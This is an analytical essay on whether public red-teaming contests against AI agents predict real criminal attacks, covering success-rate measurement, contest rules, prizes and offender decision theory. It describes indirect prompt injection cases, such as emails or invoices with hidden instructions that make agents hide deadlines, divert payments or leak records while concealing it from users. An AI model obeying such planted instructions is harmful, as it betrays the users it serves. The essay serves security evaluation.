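# Whether volunteer red teams model the adversaries that deployed AI agents will face

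## Contests to break AI agents and the claim made for them

AI companies and government institutes hold public contests in which volunteers score points, and may win money, for getting AI agents to do something harmful. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, program code or a payment service. The organisers publish the share of attacks that worked, and officials and companies treat that share as evidence of how well the agents will withstand criminals. How good that evidence is depends on how closely the volunteers resemble criminals and on which conclusion a reader draws from it.

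### How an agent works and how outsiders hijack it

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop in which an agent works into steps. The model receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may look up stored documents and reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, such as the address and text of an email. Software outside the model runs the tool and returns the result. The model adds that result to everything it has already read, and the loop repeats.

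The weakness lies in this growing text. It combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page, separated only by textual markers, whereas a conventional program has separate channels for commands and data. The model processes the whole text as a single sequence, so it can mistake a stranger's words for instructions from the developer or user.

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this mixture. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), separates two forms by what the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user and types the attack in. A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get round a model's restrictions, for instance to obtain an answer it would normally refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the agent will read, such as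 an email, a file or a web page, and hides instructions there. The user is then the victim. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, calls the indirect form agent hijacking.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included a scenario with an assistant that reads its user's mail. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent messages. One email in the inbox looks like marketing but contains an attacker's instructions for the assistant, and the attacker needs no password or flaw in the mail program to place them there. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives the user an otherwise normal report.

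### Red teams, contests and bounties

According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the term "red team" became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. In computer security, the term came to mean professionals who try to break into a building or network as a real intruder would. NIST defines AI red teaming more loosely, as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in a system. Its definition does not require testers to behave like real attackers.

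A crowd red team is a group of volunteers who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. They are paid only in prizes or bounties, if at all. A contest is a public event in which such a crowd attacks set targets under rules, usually for prizes. A bug bounty is an owner's standing offer to pay outsiders for weaknesses they report. The finders decide when to look and, within the terms of the offer, where.

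Contests have grown quickly. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-month event in which contestants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on agents built on 22 models. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes and funding from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

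### What an attack success rate counts

Contests usually report an attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, with a stated rule for counting attempts. The choice of rule can change the rate severalfold. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants tried an attack in a chat, looked at the agent's response, and then chose whether to submit the attack for judging. Without duplicates, the data contained 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The organisers divided successes by chats, which gives a rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. Another measure is the share of tasks on which at least one attack worked. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, succeeded in 0.5% of chats but on 13 of 37 tasks (35%).

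Repetition has a similar effect. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, the chance is 98%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how easily repeated sampling raises a success rate. CAISI observed the effect on five hijacking tasks, where the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every task had the same 57% chance of success on each try, the average would have reached almost 100% after 25 tries. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder than others, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

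A success rate therefore needs an accompanying threat model, a statement of who may attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what follows if they succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a formal version with three parts: a criterion for success, a probability distribution over the goals attackers might pursue, and conditions such as the attackers' resources and information. Together these define the probability that an attack pursuing a goal drawn from the distribution meets the criterion under those conditions, which the observed rate estimates. With a different set of goals or better-informed attackers, the same agent would have a different but equally valid rate.

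### The claim under test

In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post about the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, CAISI describes such events as "a better opportunity to measure" how well defences will withstand real-world attackers. It is comparing them with fixed benchmarks, which are collections of known attacks that testers rerun on each new model.

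CAISI is justified in using the word "better". In its earlier experiments, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. Attacks that red teamers then developed for that model succeeded in 81%. The old test had badly understated what people could do once they adapted to the target. Criminals adapt too, so a test that includes adaptive humans improves on one that doesn't. This improvement does not establish that the resulting rate measures how well an agent performs against criminals.

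Dziemian and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers and three CAISI staff, call their results "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability rather than real-world attack frequencies". In a single-turn attack, the agent responds once to the planted text and the attacker cannot follow up. Contestants could read the whole preceding conversation before writing an attack, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. An outsider would have to discover both separately. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off protective filters that normally surround some of the models. They add that contestants spread their effort unevenly, so readers should not treat the absolute rates as measures of a model's security in real deployment.

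Even calling the contest's success rates an "upper bound" needs some care. Contestants received a lot of information, but the rates average over every attempt, including beginners' efforts and early drafts. This makes them closer to a measure of how hard it was to find an attack than of how often a good one succeeds. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker with a finished attack therefore has odds much nearer to one in two than to the headline rate of one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5. Criminals can draft attacks in private, on their own accounts, and send out only the version that works.

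### When a red-team result is a measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues argue more broadly that people often use red-team results as measurements when the exercise doesn't support that use. They accept red teaming as an "existence proof", a way of finding examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of. They object to using success rates to call one system safer than another, or one attack stronger. Such a comparison is sound if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate is a valid estimate of its quantity.

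Published work fails on both counts. One re-examined study reported success rates of 89% for a jailbreak method and 31% for its rival. The researchers had drawn 392 responses per request for the first method and counted a success if the most promising one passed, while the rival got a single response. Errors in judging also distort results. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose attackers break each of two systems half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, the expected reported rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, the expected rate is 46%. The second system then looks clearly safer, although both are equally vulnerable and the judge's overall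 accuracy is 80% on each.

*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, held that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper's conditional position seems better for contests. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the models faced largely the same tasks, rules and judges, most of them drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and contestants did not know which model was which. The contest's ranking of models is therefore more reliable than its absolute success rates.

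The difficulty arises partly because organisers have several purposes. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes an email contest run partly for education. CSET reports that some experts think attacking a model through prompts is more like stress testing than traditional red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, neglecting the wider systems of people and software around them.

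A large number of successful attacks can also reveal very few distinct weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a small model on each collection and attacked it again. At worst, 47.5% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other. The researchers' explanation, that much of the larger collection repeated the same few tricks in new wording, is plausible, though the test covered only 40 tasks.

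### Three claims and their premises

The statement that contests measure how well defences will hold against real adversaries can mean three things. The existence claim is that a real attacker could use a weakness that volunteers found. The resistance claim is that an agent volunteers seldom or never broke will also hold against real attackers. The forecast claim is that the kinds and rates of attack in a contest resemble those the deployed agent will meet. Each depends on its own assumptions about attackers' ability, effort, access, choice of target and what they gain from success, in money or otherwise.

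| Premise | Existence claim | Resistance claim | Forecast claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Some real attacker can devise or copy the attack | Volunteers are at least as able as the best attackers | Volunteers and attackers have a similar mix of skill |
| Effort | No assumption | Volunteers tried at least as hard and as long | Both spend similar effort |
| Access | A real attacker can reach the same weak point with what they can learn | Volunteers had every route that attackers have | Both use similar routes |
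| Choice of target | No assumption | Volunteers gave this agent and task enough attention | Both choose similar agents and tasks |
| Payoff | No assumption | Prizes drew out as much effort as the gains from crime would | Both find the same goals worth pursuing |

The same feature of a contest can strengthen one claim and weaken another. Generous access strengthens the resistance claim, because volunteers who fail with inside knowledge would presumably fail without it. It weakens the existence claim, because a success may have depended on knowledge that no outsider could get. It also weakens the forecast claim, which needs the volunteers' situation to match the attackers'. Similarly, a contest among the world's best attackers would test resistance very well but would not represent ordinary crime well.

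Payoff affects an agent's resistance through the attacker's effort, since someone who expects a fortune will presumably persist longer than someone hoping for a share of a modest prize. Payoff also affects the forecast directly, but an average success rate doesn't account for it. CAISI's 57% success rate covers five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

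The mail assistant shows how a result can support the existence claim without supporting the other two. Suppose that volunteers email the assistant instructions to hide the deadline message, and it follows them. A criminal could use the same weakness, because anyone with the user's address can send the assistant instructions. But the volunteers knew that the deadline message was there, which an outsider would have to guess or find out.

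Suppose also that only 0.5% of attempts against the assistant succeeded. It would still not be safe, because a criminal who sent 1,000 such emails, each with an independent 0.5% chance of success, would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A criminal who had perfected the email beforehand would need far fewer. Even if the volunteers had never succeeded, the resistance claim would still depend on whether they had tried as hard as someone with more to gain.

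The organisers chose hiding a deadline as the attackers' goal. Few strangers profit when someone misses a deadline. A business rival might, but a thief would rather have the assistant forward a login code. Even a thousand successful attacks of this kind in a contest would result from the goals the organisers offered, and would be no reason to forecast a single one in the user's inbox.

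## Who the volunteers are and what the contests ask of them

The organisers of a contest decide which agents people attack, what harm they must cause, how much they can see and what earns a prize. The volunteers decide whether to take part and how long to keep going, whereas criminals make all of these choices themselves. Published success rates depend on both the organisers' and the volunteers' choices.

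### The main contests

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject ran from December 2024 to February 2025 as one of four official competitions at an academic conference on trustworthy machine learning. MSRC, Microsoft's security response centre, reports that contestants developed indirect prompt injections against specific defences. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the organisers held the contest because researchers had proposed many defences but had done little systematic testing against people who adapt their attacks.

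A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, organised it with money from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. Zou and colleagues report that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, about 62,000 of which succeeded. The organisers wrote 44 tasks and released them in four weekly waves. Contestants had to make agents leak confidential information, pursue goals that conflicted with their instructions, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. In one task, contestants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though its instructions listed the user's age as 14.

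Contestants broke every model on every task. Gray Swan (2025) reports success rates from 1.47% of attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. In Zou and colleagues' analysis, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Those averages must be based on a different count from the single-model rates, because the combined average is 12.7%, whereas dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the whole contest.

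Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, held over three weeks in late 2025, was smaller and narrower. It offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 tasks: 18 for agents that use tools in settings such as shopping, finance and healthcare, 15 for agents that write code, and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% of the time, the highest.

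Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack on 24 of the 37 tasks in the main rounds, which no model had managed in the spring. Part of the difference may be that attackers tried less. They made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or some 320 per task, but had made about 110,000 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, or 2,500 per task. Successes in the Arena rose roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes against Opus 4.5, possibly on more of the tasks.

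*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used a contest to test defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 and together beat all 40 challenges, which were set in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel tasks. For 29 combinations of task, model and defence, the researchers also ran an automated search in which a language model kept rewriting attacks based on earlier results. The search broke 69% of the combinations with up to 800 tries at each, while the contestants broke all 29.

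A contest's success rates depend partly on who takes part, and the defences cannot explain some of the differences between rates in this one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash running the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded on one task without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded on the same task behind a filter that screens for injections. Such a filter can only block text, so it can hardly have made the agent easier to hijack. More likely, different people attempted the two versions, or people reused on one what they had learned on the other.

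Gray Swan opened IPI Black, its largest contest by prize money, on 20 October 2026 and scheduled new tasks each week until 2 November. The $300,000 purse is slightly less than the total Gray Swan said it had paid out across all its public contests by August 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes IPI Black as a bounty on "production agent harnesses", the software in which developers run their agents for real customers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform has its safeguards on. The organisers of the 2025 Arena had asked vendors to switch off their protective filters, so the two contests would give different attack success rates even for the same model. Gray Swan does not appear to have published results from IPI Black by early December 2026.

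### How far the 2025 rates still apply

The published rates describe models that developers have since replaced. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Arena, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison probably overstates the newer model's improvement, because contestants had tuned some of the attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to Gemini 3 Pro.

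Gray Swan repeated the Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. The most detailed recent figures for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, come from a different kind of test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 11 such models on two sets of agent tasks, with the same message planted in the material each agent read. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never obeyed the message in 1,509 trials, while Inkling 1T obeyed it in 43% of trials on one set and 45% on the other. The report limits the finding to "one fixed impersonation attack", and CAISI's earlier experiment with adapted attacks is a good reason not to extend it to other attacks.

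Reflection also had Gray Swan attack Reflection's model, Beam, with an automated attacker that had learned partly from contestants' techniques. The attacker made up to 200 attempts per task. Single attempts at indirect prompt injection seldom worked, but at least one attempt succeeded in most tasks. Contestants had similar results against many models in 2025.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, had listed 19 contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations by December 2026. It also covers the newest closed models. An attacker's first attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are for jailbreaks, so they don't update the figures for indirect prompt injection.

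### Where the volunteers come from

Early events drew a broad public. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the more than 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 as a mix of subject experts, professional red-teamers, security consultants and doctoral students in computer science. The organisers had removed technical barriers so that novices could join in, even children who could not program. Gillespie and colleagues value this breadth because a company's own engineers tend to overlook harms to people unlike themselves.

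People didn't need a technical education to be good at misleading chatbots. Fredrikson told Kahn that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. At that time, contestants could break some models within minutes and usually broke the best-protected ones within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, because the attacker may have to plant text on a website or an image in a forum. Fredrikson said that, as a result, fewer people were both able and willing to attack the leading models.

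Gray Swan's community still numbers about 15,000, measured by participation in its channel on the chat service Discord, though Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people interested. That figure is a poor guide to how many people attack agents, since the 464 contestants in the Arena equal about 3% of it. Fredrikson's company also sells testing and recruits testers, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. But if he is right about the shrinking pool, success rates could fall from one year to the next either because agents have become harder to hijack or because fewer capable people are trying.

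Contestants now use language models for some of their work. In an interview published by Gray Swan, one contestant said that Claude had written a 4,225-word attack on request. The contestant's own contribution was knowing what to ask for. Criminals can get the same help, so contests that allow it are probably more realistic in this respect than contests that forbid it would be.

Ability varies widely even among committed contestants. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, only three people attempted all 29 combinations on which the automated search was also tested. The best of the three broke 75% of them, and the other two broke fewer than the search, which broke 69%. A crowd's perfect score is therefore weak evidence of any single member's ability. The crowd is a fair stand-in for a criminal market in which people sell or share working attacks, but its score overstates what one criminal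 working alone could do.

### A few people do most of the work

In the Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 contestants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. The 50 contestants with the most successes had about 88% of all successes, or roughly 150 each, and the rest averaged two or three.

Dziemian and colleagues infer from this pattern that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Persistence explains the figures at least as well. If the 50 busiest people were largely the 50 most successful, they had 88% of both the attempts and the successes, so their success rate per attempt was no better than anyone else's. They may still have been more skilled but spent their extra attempts on harder models, which would hide the difference in skill.

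Beginners did little to lower the Arena's overall success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that inexperienced people may submit most of the attacks in an open contest and so pull the average down, but in the Arena the 50 busiest participants made 88% of the attempts. Most of the failures were drafts by these heavy users. Even if everyone else's attempts had all failed, leaving them out would raise the success rate only from 3.2% to 3.6%.

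The spring 2025 contest had a similar elite. Gray Swan ranked contestants by how many different combinations of model and task they had broken. The top ten, about 0.5% of contestants, each broke between 835 and 924, and together they accounted for at least 14% of all successes. Five people tied on 924, the number of combinations that 21 models and 44 tasks would give, and the organisers separated them by speed. These five had probably broken everything that counted towards the ranking, so their scores don't show how hard a target they could have broken.

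Reusable attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three tasks, and found five. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the broadest family, which worked in 21 tasks and on nine models. These attacks presented the planted text as the controls of a simulation. Three other people each wrote an entire family, and those families worked in eight, seven and five tasks. Nine people wrote the 19 attacks in the remaining family, which worked in only three tasks.

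Successful attacks on two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when contestants discovered broadly reusable attacks like these. A model's attack success rate can therefore depend on whether one inventive person enters the contest. This hardly matters to the existence claim, since a weakness exists whoever finds it. But it weakens the resistance claim, because some agents would have looked safer than they were if the person who wrote the 63 attacks had not entered.

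### Why they take part

There is little direct evidence of volunteers' motives. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies have rewarded outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights" instead of money. (API credits are prepaid use of a company's models.) Their essay draws on their wider research into the labour behind AI and is not a survey of red-teamers. It also describes experts whom companies approached, who may differ from people who sign up for a contest.

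The incentives organisers offer suggest what they think attracts people. Gray Swan publishes rankings, and the top ten in spring 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews with the company and with the UK AI Security Institute. First-time contestants could win a prize for a single success. The October 2026 redesign of the platform adds beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing. At the DEF CON conference in 2025, the company offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks its judges found most interesting.

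At least some contestants are motivated partly by amusement. The one who had Claude write the 4,225 words chose the example partly because the result was funny, with an assistant that refused to give financial help and would discuss only why cereal is a soup. This is one person's account in a company's own publication, so it cannot show how common the motive is, but it does show that a contest can reward behaviour with no criminal use.

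The terms of a contest also affect who enters. Organisers pass successful attacks on to the models' developers, who can then train against them. People who want a job, a certificate or a place in the rankings lose nothing by this, but anyone with a profitable attack and no scruples about using it has a reason to keep it secret. Entrants are therefore likely to be people who value recognition more than what they could gain by using the attack.

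### What the prizes are worth

Divided among all participants, the prize money in each of Gray Swan's two 2025 contests came to only about $86 a person, even though one contest's prize pool was more than four times the other's.

| Contest | People | Successes | Prize money | Per person | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 contest | almost 2,000 | about 62,000 | $171,800 | $86 | $2.77 |
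| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | 464 | 8,648 | $40,000 | $86 | $4.63 |
| Contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | over 500 | – | $20,000 | under $40 | – |

Few people received close to the average. In spring 2025, Gray Swan gave cash to 161 contestants, and the rest, more than nine in ten, got nothing. The top ten won $2,555 to $9,262 each, for a total of $53,712, or 31% of the money. The other 151 winners averaged $782. Nasr and colleagues concentrated the money even more, with 73% of it going to seven ranking prizes of $250 to $8,000.

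The price per success is also misleading because $2.77 is what each success cost the organiser, not what a contestant earned for it. One more success paid nothing to somebody far down the rankings, while a few more could bring somebody just outside the top ten $500 and a job interview. Money motivates contestants through the prizes they believe they can win, so a comparison with an offender's expected gains should use the large prizes and the chance of winning them.

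IPI Black raised the prize money considerably. If it attracted 464 people, as the Arena did, the average per person would be about $650. The increase may have drawn more effort, depending on how the organisers divided the money and whether the most skilled participants had been holding back before.

Scoring rules also affect what contestants work on. The ranking in spring 2025 counted each combination of model and task once, so contestants gained more by breaking a new combination than by perfecting an attack that already worked. Nasr and colleagues awarded 5,000 points for a success, minus the number of tokens used (the word fragments a model reads), and paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Contestants who had already succeeded therefore kept trimming their attacks. When the shortened versions failed, the success rate fell, though the first break was no harder.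 A criminal has little reason to keep an attack short, and the contestant in Gray Swan's interview found long attacks much easier.

### What the organisers supply

A contestant starts with much of an attacker's preparation already done. In the Arena, the organisers chose the agent, the user's request, the harmful action and the exact place where the planted text would appear. Contestants could read the conversation and see which tools the agent had already used, but they could not see the full technical description of each tool.

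Contestants get fast feedback, whereas a stranger who emails someone's assistant usually learns nothing from a failed attempt. Contestants in the Arena saw the agent's response to every draft, and Nasr and colleagues let people watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. A contestant could then make the planted instruction more prominent if the agent had ignored it, or disguise it better if the agent had noticed it and refused.

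How much this advantage matters depends on the target. A criminal can buy access to a widely sold assistant and practice attacks on it with nearly the same feedback. A company's internal agent is harder to practice on because outsiders lack its instructions, tools and documents. Contest results therefore probably carry over better to consumer products than to internal agents.

Contestants can retry with almost no penalty. The busiest in the Arena made about 4,800 attempts each, so they cannot have felt much of a limit. They could fail thousands of times without losing an account or alerting a victim. The organisers' permission protected them from prosecution as long as they kept to the rules, and nobody lost money or data because the tools were simulated. An offender has to weigh all of these risks before starting.

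### What the rules hold back

Other rules made the contestants' work harder than a real attacker's. In the Arena, they controlled a fixed portion of one source, such as an email, and had only one turn. A real attacker can send a second message that builds on the first, or place matching instructions in an email and on the web page it links to. The spring 2025 contest did allow long exchanges in direct attacks. Zou and colleagues show one in which a user gradually persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

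The requirement to hide the harm lowered the Arena's success rates substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 53% of those also passed the test on its reply to the user, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attempts with a harmful action passed that test, so its published rate of 0.5% suggests that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealment matters much less to an attacker who needs a single payment to go through before anyone reads the agent's reply than to one who wants to stay in a system for months.

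The organisers probably also pushed the attack success rates up by running most of the models without extended reasoning. They did this so that models lacking the feature could compete on equal terms. When they replayed the collected attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% with it. This is evidence from only one model, but if others behave similarly, agents that customers use with reasoning switched on would resist attacks somewhat better than the contest suggests.

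Gray Swan did not tell contestants which models they were attacking, so they could not use what they knew about a particular product. Nasr and colleagues hid both the models' names and the defences, and contestants still beat every challenge. The researchers nevertheless recommend that labs tell human attackers about every defence in place, because a test should assume the strongest opponent.

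## What an offender weighs before attacking

A contestant is given a target and a goal, but a criminal must first decide whether an AI agent is worth attacking. Criminologists and economists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly among burglars, robbers and car thieves. Their theories provide a way to compare a contestant's reasons for starting, persisting and giving up with a thief's.

### The motivated offender

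Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory in 1979. They argued that a predatory crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet in time and space without a capable guardian. Felson and Clarke explain in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998) that the guardian is seldom a police officer and can be anyone whose presence discourages the crime, such as a neighbour or a co-worker. Many guardians do not know they are preventing crime. The theory's proponents took the offender as given. Criminologists usually use the term "motivated offender" for a person or group willing to commit a crime when a suitable chance appears.

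On this account, crime can rise without any increase in the number of offenders. Felson and Clarke attribute the growth of burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s partly to lighter television sets and partly to homes that stood empty once more women had full-time jobs. A payments agent could have a similar effect. If a firm lets an agent pay invoices that used to go through a bookkeeper who would have queried a strange one, thieves gain a new target and the firm loses a guardian.

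The rational choice perspective starts from the individual's decision to offend. *Crime and Punishment*, by the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968), assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome. In his view, offenders have much the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. *The Reasoning Criminal* (Cornish and Clarke, 1986) brought together criminologists who also treated offending as rational and adaptive but gave more weight to the immediate situation.

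The two approaches explain crime at different scales. Routine activity theory could explain why thieves have more payments agents to attack this year than last, and the rational choice perspective could explain why one thief attacks them while another sticks to stolen credit cards. *Modeling offenders' decisions* (Clarke and Cornish, 1985) separates the decision to commit a particular crime from the decisions to take up crime, to continue and to stop. A contest can provide evidence only about the decision to commit a particular crime, because it begins after people have signed up to attack.

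### A rule for one attack

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y), if q stands for the chance of conviction, Y for the income from the offence, F for the punishment expressed in money and U for the utility of a sum. The offender in this formula always receives the income. An attack on an agent often fails, so a rule for attackers also needs a chance of success. If the attacker values everything in money and neither likes nor dislikes risk, an attack is worth making when

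pV − c − qF > A

Here p is the chance of success, V is the payoff, c is the cost of the effort, tools and help, q is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment would cost the attacker, and A is the net gain from the best alternative. Each value applies to a single attempt and is the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. Rearranging the rule gives the break-even chance of success:

p* = (A + c + qF) ÷ V

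A thief might send a small firm an invoice containing hidden instructions for its payments agent. The following figures are invented. A successful attack transfers $2,000, but an accomplice who withdraws the money keeps half, so V is $1,000. Preparing and sending the invoice costs $20. The thief expects a one-in-1,000 chance of a punishment that would cost $20,000, so qF is also $20. Another fraud would earn $10 in the same time. The break-even chance of success is (10 + 20 + 20) ÷ 1,000, or 5%. If the thief thinks the attack's chance is lower than 5%, the other fraud is the better choice.

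If the payoff rises to $10,000 and everything else stays the same, the break-even chance of success falls to 0.5%, which is also the published attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. At the same success rate, an attack could therefore be worthwhile for a thief if the agent controls large payments but not if it controls small ones.

Cheaper attacks also lower the threshold. If software cut both c and A to $1 in the original example, the break-even chance would drop from 5% to 2.2%, and the expected punishment would account for $20 of the remaining $22. As attacks become cheaper, thieves' beliefs about getting caught have more influence on whether they attack.

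Deterrence research has found that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of punishment, as Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Becker infers that offenders like risk. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $500 cost the same on average, but someone who enjoys gambling prefers the first because it offers a better chance of losing nothing. Felson and Clarke explain the finding more simply, suggesting that offenders think more about whether somebody will stop them on the spot than about eventual punishment. In the original example, a thief who ignored punishment entirely would need only a 3% chance of success.

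### The same rule for a contestant

People who commit the same offence can weigh quite different things. Felson and Clarke point out that a joyrider may want a car with good acceleration, while someone who steals cars for parts may prefer an older model whose parts sell well. A red-team contestant is rather like the joyrider. The contestant and a thief may attack the same agent with the same technique, but nearly every factor in their decisions differs.

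Contestants see how the agent responds, so they can estimate their chance of success after a few tries. A thief without that feedback may abandon an agent that a contestant would have broken, or keep attacking one that cannot be broken.

Contestants and thieves have payoffs that depend on different things. Becker counts income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", so a contestant's payoff can include amusement, a place in the rankings and the hope of a job as well as prize money. None of these has to increase with the value of what the agent controls. If a contest awards the same credit for hiding a reminder as for diverting a payment, its participants have no reason to work harder on the payment, whereas a thief does. The resistance claim is therefore weakest for high-value deployments, meaning agents whose capture would give an attacker a large payoff or cause large harm.

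Volunteers may mind the effort very little, since many people attack models for fun. Some offenders enjoy it too. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviews a survey of 457 self-described Russian-speaking hackers about "flow", the state of being completely absorbed in a task. The less competent group reported more flow, although the researchers had expected the most skilled to experience it most. Enjoyment alone therefore doesn't distinguish volunteers from offenders. They are more likely to differ when the work becomes tedious, because a volunteer can stop and a thief may carry on for the money.

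Contestants who keep to the rules face no punishment (qF is zero), so a contest is a harsher test than it would be if each failure carried a risk of arrest. The difference may be small in practice, because Edwards and colleagues found that a perceived low risk of punishment is one of the motives for cybercrime.

Volunteers and thieves also have different alternatives to attacking a given agent. A contestant who gets stuck on one agent can score on an easier one, do paid work or take the evening off. Volunteers may therefore give up on a resistant agent well before a determined thief would, which makes the agent look safer than it is. A thief's main alternative is ordinary fraud. If a false invoice sent to a human clerk earns more than one sent to an agent, the thief may ignore even a badly protected agent. In that case, the contest has found a real weakness but poorly predicts attacks.

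### The steps a contest leaves out

A contest measures the hijack, which is only one part of a theft. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish applies the cognitive science idea of a script to crime. People who know the restaurant script know to enter, wait for a seat, order, eat, pay and leave. An offender's script similarly covers preparing, entering the setting, waiting for the right conditions, committing the main act, dealing with its aftermath and leaving. Some scripts continue well beyond that. A professional car thief, for example, still has to conceal the car, disguise it, find a buyer and dispose of it.

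A crime script is harder to complete than a restaurant script because the other people involved are unwilling or don't know they are taking part. Any step can fail. The table applies Cornish's steps to the theft from a payments agent. Its last column shows whether each difference makes a contest's success rate too high or too low as an estimate of the chance that a thief ends up with money.

| Step | Thief | Contestant | Bias |
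|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Finds a firm with an agent, learns what the agent reads and arranges an account to receive money | Receives the agent, task and goal from the organisers | Upward |
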